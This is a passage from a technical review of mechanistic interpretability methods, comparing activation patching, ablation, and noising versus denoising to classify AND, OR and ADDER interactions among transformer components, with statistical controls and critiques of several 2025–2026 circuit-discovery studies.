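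Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained from scratch on an artificial lookup task. In one of them, patching a single MLP layer flipped 85% of answers, but ablating the same layer still left 57% of answers correct.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) extends the work to a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each of five pairs of IOI prompts, Khemais searched 364 heads and MLP layers for a set of up to six that together restored the right answer when patched. Khemais then zeroed the same components and compared the effect with that of patching. When the set included both a head and an MLP layer, Khemais also ran the four-run test on one of each.

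| Names | Recovery from patching | Gap between patching and ablation | Size of pair excess ÷ single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.124 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.327 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.066 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | no MLP layer in set |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | no MLP layer in set |

A recovery of 1 means that patching fully restored the clean result. The gaps are large, but they come from one model and one task, and each row is a single pair of prompts. They also can't be attributed to the replacement value alone, because Khemais patched clean values into the run on the swapped prompt but set components to zero in the clean run, which changed the prompt and the direction of the intervention too. The gap is smallest in the one case where patching worked poorly. Khemais calls the results mixed and says they do not support generalising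 to other models or tasks. They are good evidence that patching and ablation can give different results for the same components, but they don't show how much the two usually differ.

A simple safeguard is to repeat the test with another replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this for whole circuits, repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. If the sign of a pair's excess changes with the replacement value, neither result reliably shows that the pair is AND or OR.

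Researchers also need to check that their code removes the heads they intend to remove. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side and then mixes them through one matrix. Huang audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes a little of every head instead of all of one. A pair test run with that code would not have tested the two chosen heads. The program's estimates of the heads' effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two sets of estimates shared none of their top five heads.

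### Statistical controls

An excess has to be compared with a baseline. Huang used half of the copying prompts to choose five heads and tested them on the other half, where ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and another 1,000 from the same layers as the chosen heads. The average effects were 0.029 and 0.051, respectively, and no random set had as large an effect as the chosen five.

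This control took little compute because Huang only averaged single effects that had already been recorded. A control for pairs needs one new joint run per pair. The control pairs should come from the same layers as the tested pairs and have similar single effects, since a curved scale produces a larger false excess for components with larger effects. Random sets of components are often too weak a comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all of its random sets, which is easy to do if most connections contribute little to the task.

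*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the whole method on networks with randomised weights and counting how often they score as well as the trained one. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead fish that seemed to show activity until researchers corrected for the number of tests. This control catches a method that finds structure in anything. It does not establish that a pair is unusual within the trained model, so matched pairs are still needed.

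The excess also needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the excess, and repeats this many times. Each prompt's four scores must be resampled together because they are correlated. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples when checking whether a circuit is stable, and Huang used 2,000 for intervals on single effects.

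Rerunning the same code with the same random seed tests very little. Huang's reruns reproduced every saved result exactly. A larger run was more informative. The five heads affected copying more than arithmetic by 0.139 (p = 0.078) with 200 examples, but by only 0.056 (p = 0.274) with 500. New seeds should change the prompts and any randomly chosen replacement values. Researchers who train their own models should also vary the training seed.

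Searching across many pairs makes false positives much more likely. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 515 of them even if none interacted. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls for statisticians to develop corrections for this kind of screening. The simplest current method, Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a pair would need a p-value below about 0.000005. A comparison with 1,000 random draws cannot produce a p-value below about 0.001, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold would take more than 200,000 draws. Picking ten promising pairs on one set of prompts and testing only those on another takes much less computation, because the threshold is then 0.005.

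Testing on new data also helps catch patterns that fit only the cases that suggested them. In the small transformers, Khemais first saw a clean gap in interaction size between 14 ablations that the theory predicted well and those that it predicted badly. Khemais then turned this gap into a rule and applied it, unchanged, to all 39 possible ablations, and nine broke it. A weaker pattern remained, in which the theory's predictions tended to be worse when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

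With enough prompts, even an excess of 0.004 logits can be statistically significant, so researchers should decide in advance how large an excess would matter.

### What to report for a pair

A sound report of a pair should include:

- the model, the prompts, the exact point of intervention and the replacement value
- all four scores in logits, with a second scale as a check and any floor or ceiling marked
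- the excess on each prompt, or at least its spread and the result for each type of prompt
- an interval on the average excess, from prompts that played no part in choosing the pair
- the excess of matched control pairs, and the number of pairs tested
- the result with a second replacement value

A pair can fairly be called "OR-like on this task" or "AND-like on this task" if the sign of the excess stays the same across these checks and the pair's single effects also fit the pattern. If the sign changes with the scale or the replacement value, it is better to publish the four scores without either label.

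## Patching in both directions to tell AND from OR

The four-run test needs a new run for every pair of components, which means more than 10,000 runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Patching each head twice, once in each direction, and comparing the two effects takes only 288. Noising puts a component's corrupted activation into the clean run, and denoising puts its clean activation into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, and their effects differ when components have an AND or OR dependency.

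### What each direction detects

Suppose components A and B both feed a third component, C, and only C affects the output directly. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run.

If C is an AND of A and B, noising either input turns C off and the behaviour disappears, so noising reveals both inputs. Denoising A alone turns A on in a run where B is still off, so C stays off and nothing changes. Denoising B alone fails for the same reason, so denoising one input at a time reveals neither.

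If C needs only one of the two, noising A has no effect because B keeps C on. Denoising A has the full effect because A alone is enough to turn C on. The same holds for B, so denoising reveals both inputs of an OR and noising reveals neither. Patching C itself has an effect in both directions, whether C is an AND or an OR.

The formula for the four-run test, v = v₀ + ax + by + mxy, gives the same result for partial dependencies. Noising A starts with both components present and removes A, which lowers the score by a + m. Denoising A starts with neither present and adds A, which raises the score by a. The two effects differ by m, the interaction term. The table uses the same four cases as the earlier table of ablations, and the model scores 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one.

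| Case | Drop from noising A | Rise from denoising A | Drop minus rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| OR | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Additive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Partial OR | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

If A and B carry the whole difference between the two prompts, patching in both directions is equivalent to the four-run test. The clean run has both components, the corrupted run has neither, noising A leaves only B, and denoising A leaves only A.

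In a real model, many other components differ between the prompts too. Noising A tests it with all of them clean, and denoising A tests it with all of them corrupted. The difference between the two effects is the sum of all interactions between A and the rest of the model. It can show that A has AND-like or OR-like partners, but not which components they are. If A is in an AND with one component and an OR with another, the two interactions can cancel and make A look additive.

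*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the usual interpretation of noising, which is that a drop in performance indicates that the noised component is necessary. Even if denoising a component by itself restores no performance, that component may still be essential.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" example

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words at that position and raises the logit of "Prize". No other part of the model affects this completion. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

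Noising identifies four necessary parts: the embeddings of "Nobel" and "Peace" (the vectors that represent the words when they enter the model), the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings "Nobel" to a position that still holds a random word, and restoring the embedding of "Peace" does not supply "Nobel". The neuron needs both words, so its inputs form an AND.

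Denoising the neuron works because its clean activation comes from a run in which everything before it was clean. The patch therefore includes the head's clean effect on the neuron without restoring the head itself. As a result, a late component can pass the denoising test while the components it depends on fail it.

The result depends on the corrupted prompt, and patching can't reveal an AND if that prompt leaves one of the AND's inputs intact. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also using prompts in which only one of the words is random. If the corrupted prompt is "X Peace", where X is a random word, "Peace" is already in place, so restoring the head is enough to bring back "Prize". The head now passes both tests, although the model's wiring is the same. If the prompt is "Nobel Y", restoring the head changes nothing because the head was already copying "Nobel".

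Path patching can show how the parts connect. It changes what one component receives from another without changing what the sender passes to other components. In this example, denoising the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the behaviour. To preserve the behaviour while noising everything else, a researcher has to leave both of those paths clean, along with the path from the head to the neuron. Successful denoising thus identifies a cross-section of the circuit, while noising can trace the whole circuit.

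### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues turned this asymmetry into a procedure for classifying a model's connections. Each connection runs from a sender to a receiver that reads the sender's output. Of the gates described earlier, AND and OR gates have receivers that are either on or off, while an ADDER gate has a receiver whose level rises with each active sender.

They built a toy transformer to show all three gates. It has one layer, two heads and a residual stream of one number. The input is zero, so each head outputs a constant 1, and ablation sets that output to 0. The two outputs sum to x, and the function applied to x determines the gate. These functions use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

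| Gate | Function | Both heads on | One head on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

For the ADDER, Chen and colleagues raised the second head's constant to 1.5 so that the two contributions differ.

They then considered what three common methods of finding circuits would recover. All three normally use noising:

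- ACDC is a greedy search. It starts with the whole model, works backwards from the output and tries removing each connection in turn. If a removal barely changes the output, the connection stays out for the rest of the search.
- EAP estimates the effect of removing each connection from a gradient, multiplying the slope of the output by the change in the activation. Every other connection stays in place.
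- Edge Pruning learns a mask that decides which connections to keep. It trains the mask to match the full model's output with as few connections as possible.

With noising, ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP all recover both inputs of the toy AND. On the toy OR, ACDC removes the first input without any effect because the second is still there. Removing the second would then turn the output off, so ACDC keeps it. Which input it recovers therefore depends on the search order. Edge Pruning also keeps only one input, because a second would not improve the match, and the mask's starting values determine which one it keeps. EAP recovers neither, because the OR function is flat at x = 2 and the gradient for both heads is therefore zero.

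Denoising reverses these results, while both inputs of an ADDER are recoverable in either direction.

| Method | AND inputs, noising | OR inputs, noising | AND inputs, denoising | OR inputs, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | both | one | one | both |
| EAP | both | neither | neither | both |
| Edge Pruning | both | one | one | both |

Chen and colleagues therefore run a search once in each direction and compare the two circuits. They label a connection AND if only the noising circuit contains it, OR if only the denoising circuit does, and ADDER if both do. To build a combined circuit, they add the two effects for ACDC and EAP and average the two masks for Edge Pruning. Searching in the second direction at most doubles the computation.

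They also derive the smallest set of connections that a circuit needs to be faithful or complete. A faithful circuit can perform the task alone, which requires every AND input, every ADDER input and one input of each OR. A complete circuit is one whose removal destroys the behaviour, which requires every OR input, every ADDER input and one input of each AND. The first result explains why noising is the standard choice, since it finds small, faithful circuits, although it misses the substitutes.

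The second result holds only for gates that feed the output directly, an assumption that Chen and colleagues state in an earlier version of the paper. In their example, an AND and an OR both feed an ADDER, with six connections in total. By their rule, the smallest complete circuit has five of these connections. But cutting the ADDER's two inputs disconnects everything, so two connections are enough to pass the removal test.

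### Evidence from GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the labels by removing one or two connections into the same receiver in GPT-2 small, in the experiment mentioned earlier. Their summary figures below are KL divergences, and a higher number means that more of the gate's effect remains. The last column shows the ablation excess calculated from those figures.

| Label | Both kept | Only first kept | Only second kept | Both removed | Ablation excess |
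|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 | +0.03 |

These are close to ideal gates. Part of the agreement follows from the labeling, since a connection is labeled OR only if removing it alone did little. The joint removals are a better test, because removing two OR connections together would have had no effect if neither mattered. Instead, it had 14 times the effect of the two separate removals combined.

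Chen and colleagues also compared whole circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections on three tasks. One was the indirect object task. The others were a "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and a grammatical task, in which it must complete "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". On all three, removing a circuit found by patching in both directions did more damage than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. The table gives accuracy on the indirect object task after removal, so lower accuracy means the circuit was more complete.

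| Method | Connections removed | Noising circuit | Denoising circuit | Combined circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100 | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| EAP | 100 | 74% | 53% | 51% |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 76% | 67% | 66% |
| ACDC | 5,000 | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| EAP | 5,000 | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 21% | 11% | 11% |

The improvement is largest for EAP, as the theory predicts, because EAP recovers no OR inputs with noising. But denoising alone produces most of the gain for every method except ACDC with 100 connections, where it produces half. The theory also predicts that EAP with denoising should fail the removal test, because it misses every AND input, yet its circuits are almost as complete as the combined ones. This is possibly because the gates in real circuits are connected to each other, so cutting a connection elsewhere can disable an AND whose inputs the search missed.

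The combined circuits also did better under the older definition of completeness, which compares the circuit with the full model after both are damaged in the same way. Across 30 sampled subsets of two to five components, the average incompleteness score was 0.3 for the combined circuits and between 1.2 and 1.6 for circuits from the three original methods. This result is useful because it means the support for the combined circuits does not depend on the removal test alone.

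If noising searches pick one OR input arbitrarily, repeated searches should find different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of circuits differed. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the indirect object task, pairs of noising circuits differed on more connections than pairs of combined circuits, by an average of 510 for Edge Pruning, 127 for ACDC and 15 for EAP. The gap is smallest for EAP because EAP doesn't choose arbitrarily between OR inputs. The gap for Edge Pruning could also come from averaging two separately trained masks, which would make the result more stable even if the model contained no OR gates.

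The most informative evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' comparison of their labels with the roles that Wang and colleagues had given the heads years earlier, which played no part in the labelling. AND receivers mostly had senders with different roles. For example, induction heads needed both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and name-movers needed both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR receivers almost always had senders with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. ADDER connections often came from MLP layers and tended to span more layers than the others. The AND and OR patterns are what one would expect if AND inputs supply different information and OR inputs are interchangeable. But Chen and colleagues inspected only one circuit from one search method, and they don't report how often random connections would show the same patterns.

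The three name-movers feed the output through an ADDER, even though ablating them activates their backups, as in an OR. The results differ because the ADDER was found by patching connections instead of ablating whole heads. Cutting the connection from a name-mover to the output leaves the backups' inputs unchanged, so the backups don't respond. Ablating the whole head changes those inputs too. An OR that depends on later heads compensating for an ablated head can therefore look additive when each connection is patched separately.

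### Where the labels go wrong

The labels depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it contains ADDER connections that the smaller circuit leaves out, and the rule mislabels them as AND. If the denoising circuit is larger, the rule mislabels its extra connections as OR. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping a noising circuit at 100 connections while varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. The best ratios across methods and tasks were between 1.03 and 1.12 noising connections for each denoising connection, so they chose circuits of roughly equal size.

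If the noising and denoising circuits are the same size, they must produce equal numbers of AND and OR labels, even for a task that relies on many ANDs and hardly any ORs. This is because the number of AND labels is the size of the noising circuit minus the connections the two circuits share, and the number of OR labels is the size of the denoising circuit minus those same connections. The balance between AND and OR labels therefore reflects the experimenter's choice of sizes, and does not measure how common each gate is in the model.

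The share of ADDER labels, by contrast, varies with the search method. Among 5,000 connections for the indirect object task, Edge Pruning labelled 57% as ADDER, while ACDC gave no label to more than 41%. Both results are for the same model and task, so at most one of these proportions can be correct for the model. Chen and colleagues explain that Edge Pruning tends to select connections with large individual effects, which makes it less likely to select the inputs of ANDs and ORs.

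The toy results imply that ACDC and Edge Pruning also mislabel one input of every AND and OR gate as ADDER. For an OR gate, each method recovers one input with noising and both with denoising, so the input that appears in both circuits gets the label ADDER and only the other gets the label OR. EAP avoids this because it recovers either all of a gate's inputs or none.

Patching one component at a time can miss a gate that feeds another gate, in both directions. Suppose C is on if either A or B is on, and the behaviour needs both C and another component, D. Noising A has no effect because B keeps C on. Denoising A turns C on, but D is still corrupted, so the output does not change. The same is true of B. An AND that feeds an OR can be missed in the same way. Chen and colleagues note a version of this problem for ACDC, which can miss ORs that lie beneath an AND. One remedy is to measure the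 activation of the receiving component, here C, instead of the final output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend internal measures, such as a name-mover's attention to the right name, for some purposes.

Some relationships fit none of the three gates. For example, an XOR receiver is on when exactly one of its two senders is on. The receiver is off in both the clean and the corrupted run, and patching either sender in either direction turns it on, so the rule labels both connections ADDER. But the two effects don't add, because patching both senders leaves the receiver off.

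The rule also mislabels inhibition. Suppose A turns C on unless B is also on. In the clean run, A and B are both on, so C is off. Noising B turns C on, while noising A does nothing. In the corrupted run, A and B are both off. Denoising A turns C on, while denoising B does nothing. The rule therefore labels B's connection AND and A's connection OR, although C is neither an AND nor an OR. This matters for the indirect object circuit, which includes heads that suppress names. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the XOR problem but argue that their labels cover every connection in the two circuits. This is true because every connection must be in one circuit or both, but it does not make the labels correct.

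In the earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the added connections do not make combined circuits significantly more faithful than noising circuits, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical. Their theory predicts this result for ACDC and Edge Pruning, since one input of each OR is enough to perform the task. The added connections should be more useful for removing a behaviour. In a small test of this, Chen and colleagues looked for the circuit behind a model's harmful responses. The intact model reproduced 92.7% of these responses. Removing the circuit found by EAP lowered this to 29.2%, compared with 31.4% for Edge Pruning and 13.2% for their combined method. They do not report how much harmless ability the model lost, so the test does not show that the larger drop came from a more precise removal.

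### When one component feeds the other

So far, A and B have been separate inputs to a third component. Now suppose that A feeds B, and only B feeds the output. Noising A also corrupts B, so noising either one removes the behaviour, and both are necessary, as in an AND. Denoising A lets B recompute its clean value, so denoising either one restores the behaviour, and both are also sufficient, as in an OR.

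The sorting rule would classify the two components as ADDER because both pass both tests, but their effects are not additive. If the clean score is 4 and the corrupted score is 1, noising either component alone or both together lowers the score by 3. The ablation excess is −3, the same as for a perfect AND.

The two directions give conflicting results because B depends on A. If A and B were separate inputs, noising A and denoising B would produce the same state, with A corrupted and B clean. In a chain, noising A also corrupts B, while denoising B makes B clean.

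A researcher can recognise a chain by noising A while holding B at its clean value:

| Structure | Noising A | Denoising A | Noising A with B held clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain from A to B | behaviour lost | behaviour restored | no change |
| AND | behaviour lost | no change | behaviour lost |
| OR | no change | behaviour restored | no change |
| Additive | part lost | part restored | part lost |

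In the chain, freezing B blocks the only route from A to the output, so the damage from noising A disappears. In an AND, the damage remains because A has its own connection to the receiver.

Path patching gives the same information one connection at a time. In a pure chain, corrupting the connection from A to B destroys the behaviour, and corrupting any direct connection from A to the output has no effect. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish such a chain from a structure in which A affects the output directly while B reads from A and amplifies or cancels part of the effect, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for this case.

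Chen and colleagues already patch connections, but that alone does not solve the problem. The connections from A to B and from B to the output both pass both tests, so both get the label ADDER. The earlier version of the paper allowed an ADDER to have just one sender, which makes the label harmless but uninformative. The final version requires several senders, so a single link in a chain fits none of the definitions, although the sorting rule still gives it a label. Some of the connections labelled ADDER in GPT-2 small may be such links.

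Chains also offer a simpler explanation than an AND gate for some negative ablation excesses, such as the −1.806 that Shreyas and colleagues measured for attention heads and MLP neurons in AlphaMed-8B. Suppose that the heads affect the answer partly through those neurons and partly by other routes, and that all the effects add up. The damage from ablating the heads that occurs by the other routes would then be the joint effect minus the neurons' own effect (5.822 − 2.071, or 3.751), and the remaining 1.806 of the heads' 5.557 would pass through the neurons. Adding the two single effects counts that 1.806 twice, which accounts for the entire excess.

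Researchers could test this explanation by ablating the heads while holding the neurons at their clean values. If it is correct, the damage should fall from 5.557 to about 3.751. If the heads and neurons are instead separate inputs to an AND, the damage should stay at 5.557.

Freezing creates a combination, a corrupted A with a clean B, that the model would never produce by itself, and later components may respond to it in unusual ways. Path patching also takes more work, because a model has far more connections than components. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts of the model and using path patching only once the search has narrowed.

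Many real dependencies combine a chain with an AND. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" model, the head feeds the neuron, but the neuron activates only if "Peace" is also present. With random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising the head does nothing, so the head looks like part of an AND. With "X Peace" as the corrupted prompt, denoising the head restores the behaviour, so the head and neuron look like a pure chain. Repeating the patching in both directions with more than one corrupted prompt helps in deciding which description fits.

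### Using the gates to guide fine-tuning

If one task has a substitute for a connection, a researcher could change that connection for another task without harming the first. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The method finds one circuit for what the model should forget and another for what it should retain. It translates the gates into logical statements, then uses a program called a SAT solver to look for a choice of parts to keep and parts to change that satisfies both sets of statements. Parts for which no choice works are in conflict.

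Logical statements cannot represent partial contributions, so CLUE treats every ADDER as an OR in the circuit to forget and as an AND in the circuit to retain. Both choices are cautious, because the method counts the unwanted behaviour as removed only when all the inputs are removed, and the wanted behaviour as safe only when all the inputs are kept. Mislabelling an ADDER as an AND in the circuit to forget is riskier, because the solver may then remove only one input and leave much of the behaviour in place.

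Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating by Old Maps*, 2026) applied the same scheme to ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They asked whether it helps to find a task's circuit first and then train only its components, which are weight matrices in attention and MLP blocks. They trained the models on a target task together with a general question-answering task that the models were supposed to retain, and extracted circuits repeatedly during training.

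The gates matter for their measure of conflict between the two tasks. Counting the components that the two circuits share would overstate the conflict, because a shared component may have a substitute. So they used a SAT solver to find the smallest set of logical statements that cannot all hold at once.

The main comparison on Mistral-7B was between training the whole model, training 800 components from the circuit, and training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, training only the circuit components worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training the random ones. When the number of components was varied from 500 to 4,000, accuracy on arithmetic ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 with circuit components and from 0.72 to 0.75 with random ones. The average number of conflicting statements was also nearly the same, at about 1,135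 with circuit components and 1,141 with random ones. The benefit evidently came from training fewer components, regardless of which ones were chosen.

They attribute this to circuits moving during training, which makes a circuit found beforehand out of date. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs, and a circuit extracted after fine-tuning was a better guide to which components to train. In an unlearning test on biological knowledge, which relies more on MLPs, training the circuit's components removed slightly more knowledge than training random ones (0.736 against 0.716, where 1 means that the model gets every question wrong). For induction, a skill that relies on attention, the scores were almost identical (0.955 and 0.952).

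Mislabelled gates could also have contributed to the poor results, and the study does not separate the two explanations. It compares circuit components with random ones, but it does not compare circuits found by patching in both directions with circuits found by noising alone. Any errors in the labels, including those caused by unequal circuit sizes, chains and inhibition, also affect its conflict counts. The results do not support using AND and OR labels from before training to choose which attention components to train.

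## Interactions among more than two components

The computation needed to test every set of components grows quickly with the size of the sets. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 triples and more than 17 million sets of four. At one extra run per set, testing every triple takes about 47 times as much computation as testing every pair. Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads, has more than 178 million triples.

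Ranking the heads by single effect and combining only the top ones limits the number of tests, since twenty heads form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. However, it excludes the members of an OR, which a joint test should find, because their single effects are small. Ranking by denoising effect keeps them but drops the members of ANDs. Taking the top heads from both rankings is better, but still misses components whose gate feeds a gate of the other type.

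### Three components at once

As in the two-component formula, let x, y and z be 1 when A, B and C are present and 0 when they are ablated. A three-way AND then has the score xyz. A three-way OR fails only when all three are absent, so its score is

1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) = x + y + z − xy − xz − yz + xyz.

A three-way AND and a three-way OR both have a third-order term of +1, so only their lower-order terms distinguish them. A positive interaction term indicates AND for pairs, but applying that rule to triples would mislabel every three-way OR as AND. The highest-order term of an AND is always positive, while that of an OR is positive for an odd number of components and negative for an even number.

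The ablation excess is also not enough when a structure mixes AND and OR. In every row below, the model scores 1 when intact and 0 when all three components are ablated.

| Structure | Score | Sum of single effects | Ablation excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B and C | xyz | 3 | −2 |
| A or B or C | x + y + z − xy − xz − yz + xyz | 0 | +1 |
| A or (B and C) | x + yz − xyz | 0 | +1 |
| A and (B or C) | xy + xz − xyz | 1 | 0 |

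The second and third structures have the same single effects and the same excess. Ablating A and B together distinguishes them, because C alone can then sustain the behaviour in the second structure but not in the third. In the last structure, ablating B and C together shows that they matter as well as A. Without that test, the structure looks additive and A appears to be responsible for all of the behaviour.

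Three components have eight possible states. Testing all three pairs covers seven of them, so covering all eight takes only one more run. Choosing which triples to test is the difficult part.

### Why pair scores can miss a triple

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar and colleagues prove that a single score per pair can hide or distort a dependency among three inputs. Their example is a three-way XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. They ablate an input by replacing it with a random bit. If any input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its average is ½. The output is fixed only when all three inputs are kept. The average output is therefore ½ + d·xyz, where x, y and z are each 1 if that input is kept and 0 if it is ablated, and d is ½ if the correct output is 1 and −½ if it is 0. This formula has no terms for single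 inputs or pairs.

Researchers often summarise such results with an interaction index, which combines the scores of many coalitions (sets of inputs kept) into one number per pair. Several indices extend the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over the possible sets of other inputs. For the XOR, the pair's interaction is zero without the third input and ±½ with it, so the index gives every pair ±¼. This suggests three pairwise dependencies that do not exist. Two other indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP, give every pair zero, which does not reveal the dependency among all three inputs.

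*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) collects conversion formulas for these indices. By these formulas, Shapley-Taylor gives pairs zero only when it also reports triples. If it stops at pairs, it divides the triple's effect equally among them, giving each ±1/6. Adding the triple's own term to the report fixes this.

The three XOR inputs form an AND under the definition of dependency used for model components, because no smaller subset of them has any effect. Coalition scores show which inputs are needed for the output, but not what function the model computes from them.

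### Every coalition of ten IOI heads

As an alternative to pair indices, Aghilar and colleagues measure how much a component contributes in every possible context. Let g(h | C) be the improvement in the score from adding component h to a model that has kept only the coalition C from the components under study. Each component then gets three numbers:

- unique part: U = the smallest gain over all C
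- redundant part: R = the gain when C is empty, minus U
- synergistic part: S = the largest gain over all C, minus the gain when C is empty

In a perfect OR of A and B, A adds 1 on its own and 0 when B is already present, so R is 1 and S is 0. In a perfect AND, A adds 0 on its own and 1 when B is already present, so R is 0 and S is 1.

These labels assume that a coalition is the set of components kept. If C were instead the set of ablated components, an empty C would be the intact model, where A's gain is 0 in the OR and 1 in the AND, so the two labels would swap.

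The experiment on ten IOI heads mentioned earlier used mean ablation and five samples of 30 prompts, and left the other 134 heads intact. Evaluating all 1,024 coalitions took about 21 minutes on one CPU. Gains are in logits.

| Head | Role | Gain alone | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
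| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

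Aghilar and colleagues emphasise heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, which they describe as nearly invisible to patching one component at a time. This holds only for the "gain alone" column, which measures the effect of restoring one head while the other nine are ablated. A name-mover restored without the S-inhibition heads has little to steer it towards the right name. Denoising is known to miss ANDs in this way. Wang and colleagues had already included all three heads in their circuit.

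The interaction term for each pair is calculated in each of the 256 contexts formed by the other eight heads. A pair's synergy is the largest positive value, and its redundancy is the magnitude of the most negative value, so the same pair can have both. A later repeat of the analysis used 26 heads. The table gives averages over the pairs in each group.

| Role pair | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
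|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction + S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Induction + previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Name-mover + name-mover | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Duplicate-token + S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| S-inhibition + S-inhibition | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Duplicate-token + induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

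The ten-head results fit the known circuit in two ways. Previous-token, induction and S-inhibition heads form a chain, and neighbouring pairs in that chain are almost purely synergistic. Duplicate-token and induction heads provide two routes to the same signal, and their pair is purely redundant. With 26 heads, the first pattern largely holds, but synergy between duplicate-token and induction heads rises from 0.000 to 0.198, so their interaction is no longer purely redundant. The 0.000 comes from a single pair of heads, while the 0.198 is an average over 12 pairs.

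In the ten-head experiment, both the name-mover pairs and the S-inhibition pairs have more synergy than redundancy, so the caption is wrong to call pairs with the same role "redundancy-dominated", and the appendix is wrong to count this as a confirmed prediction. With 26 heads, the two scores are nearly equal. The synergy results are also inconsistent. The appendix names heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy minus redundancy of 0.193, but the average for their group, induction and S-inhibition, is 0.380.

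Taking the maximum over contexts also inflates the scores. If a pair had no interaction in any context but each estimate had an independent random error, the largest of 256 estimates would average about 2.8 standard deviations above zero. Averaging over five samples of prompts does not remove this bias, because each sample contributes its own maximum. The entries of 0.000 suggest that the errors are small for at least some pairs, since the interaction never took the opposite sign. It would be safer to report the average interaction over contexts as well as the extremes.

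A high redundancy score does not always mean that one head can substitute for another. In the 26-head run, the negative name-mover 10.7 has the largest redundant part, 3.068. Restoring this head alone raises the logit difference by 1.052, but restoring it in another context lowers the difference by 2.016. A substitute would add nothing when its partner is present, whereas this head lowers the logit difference. This is probably because the head suppresses names, which helps when the most prominent name is wrong and hurts when it is right.

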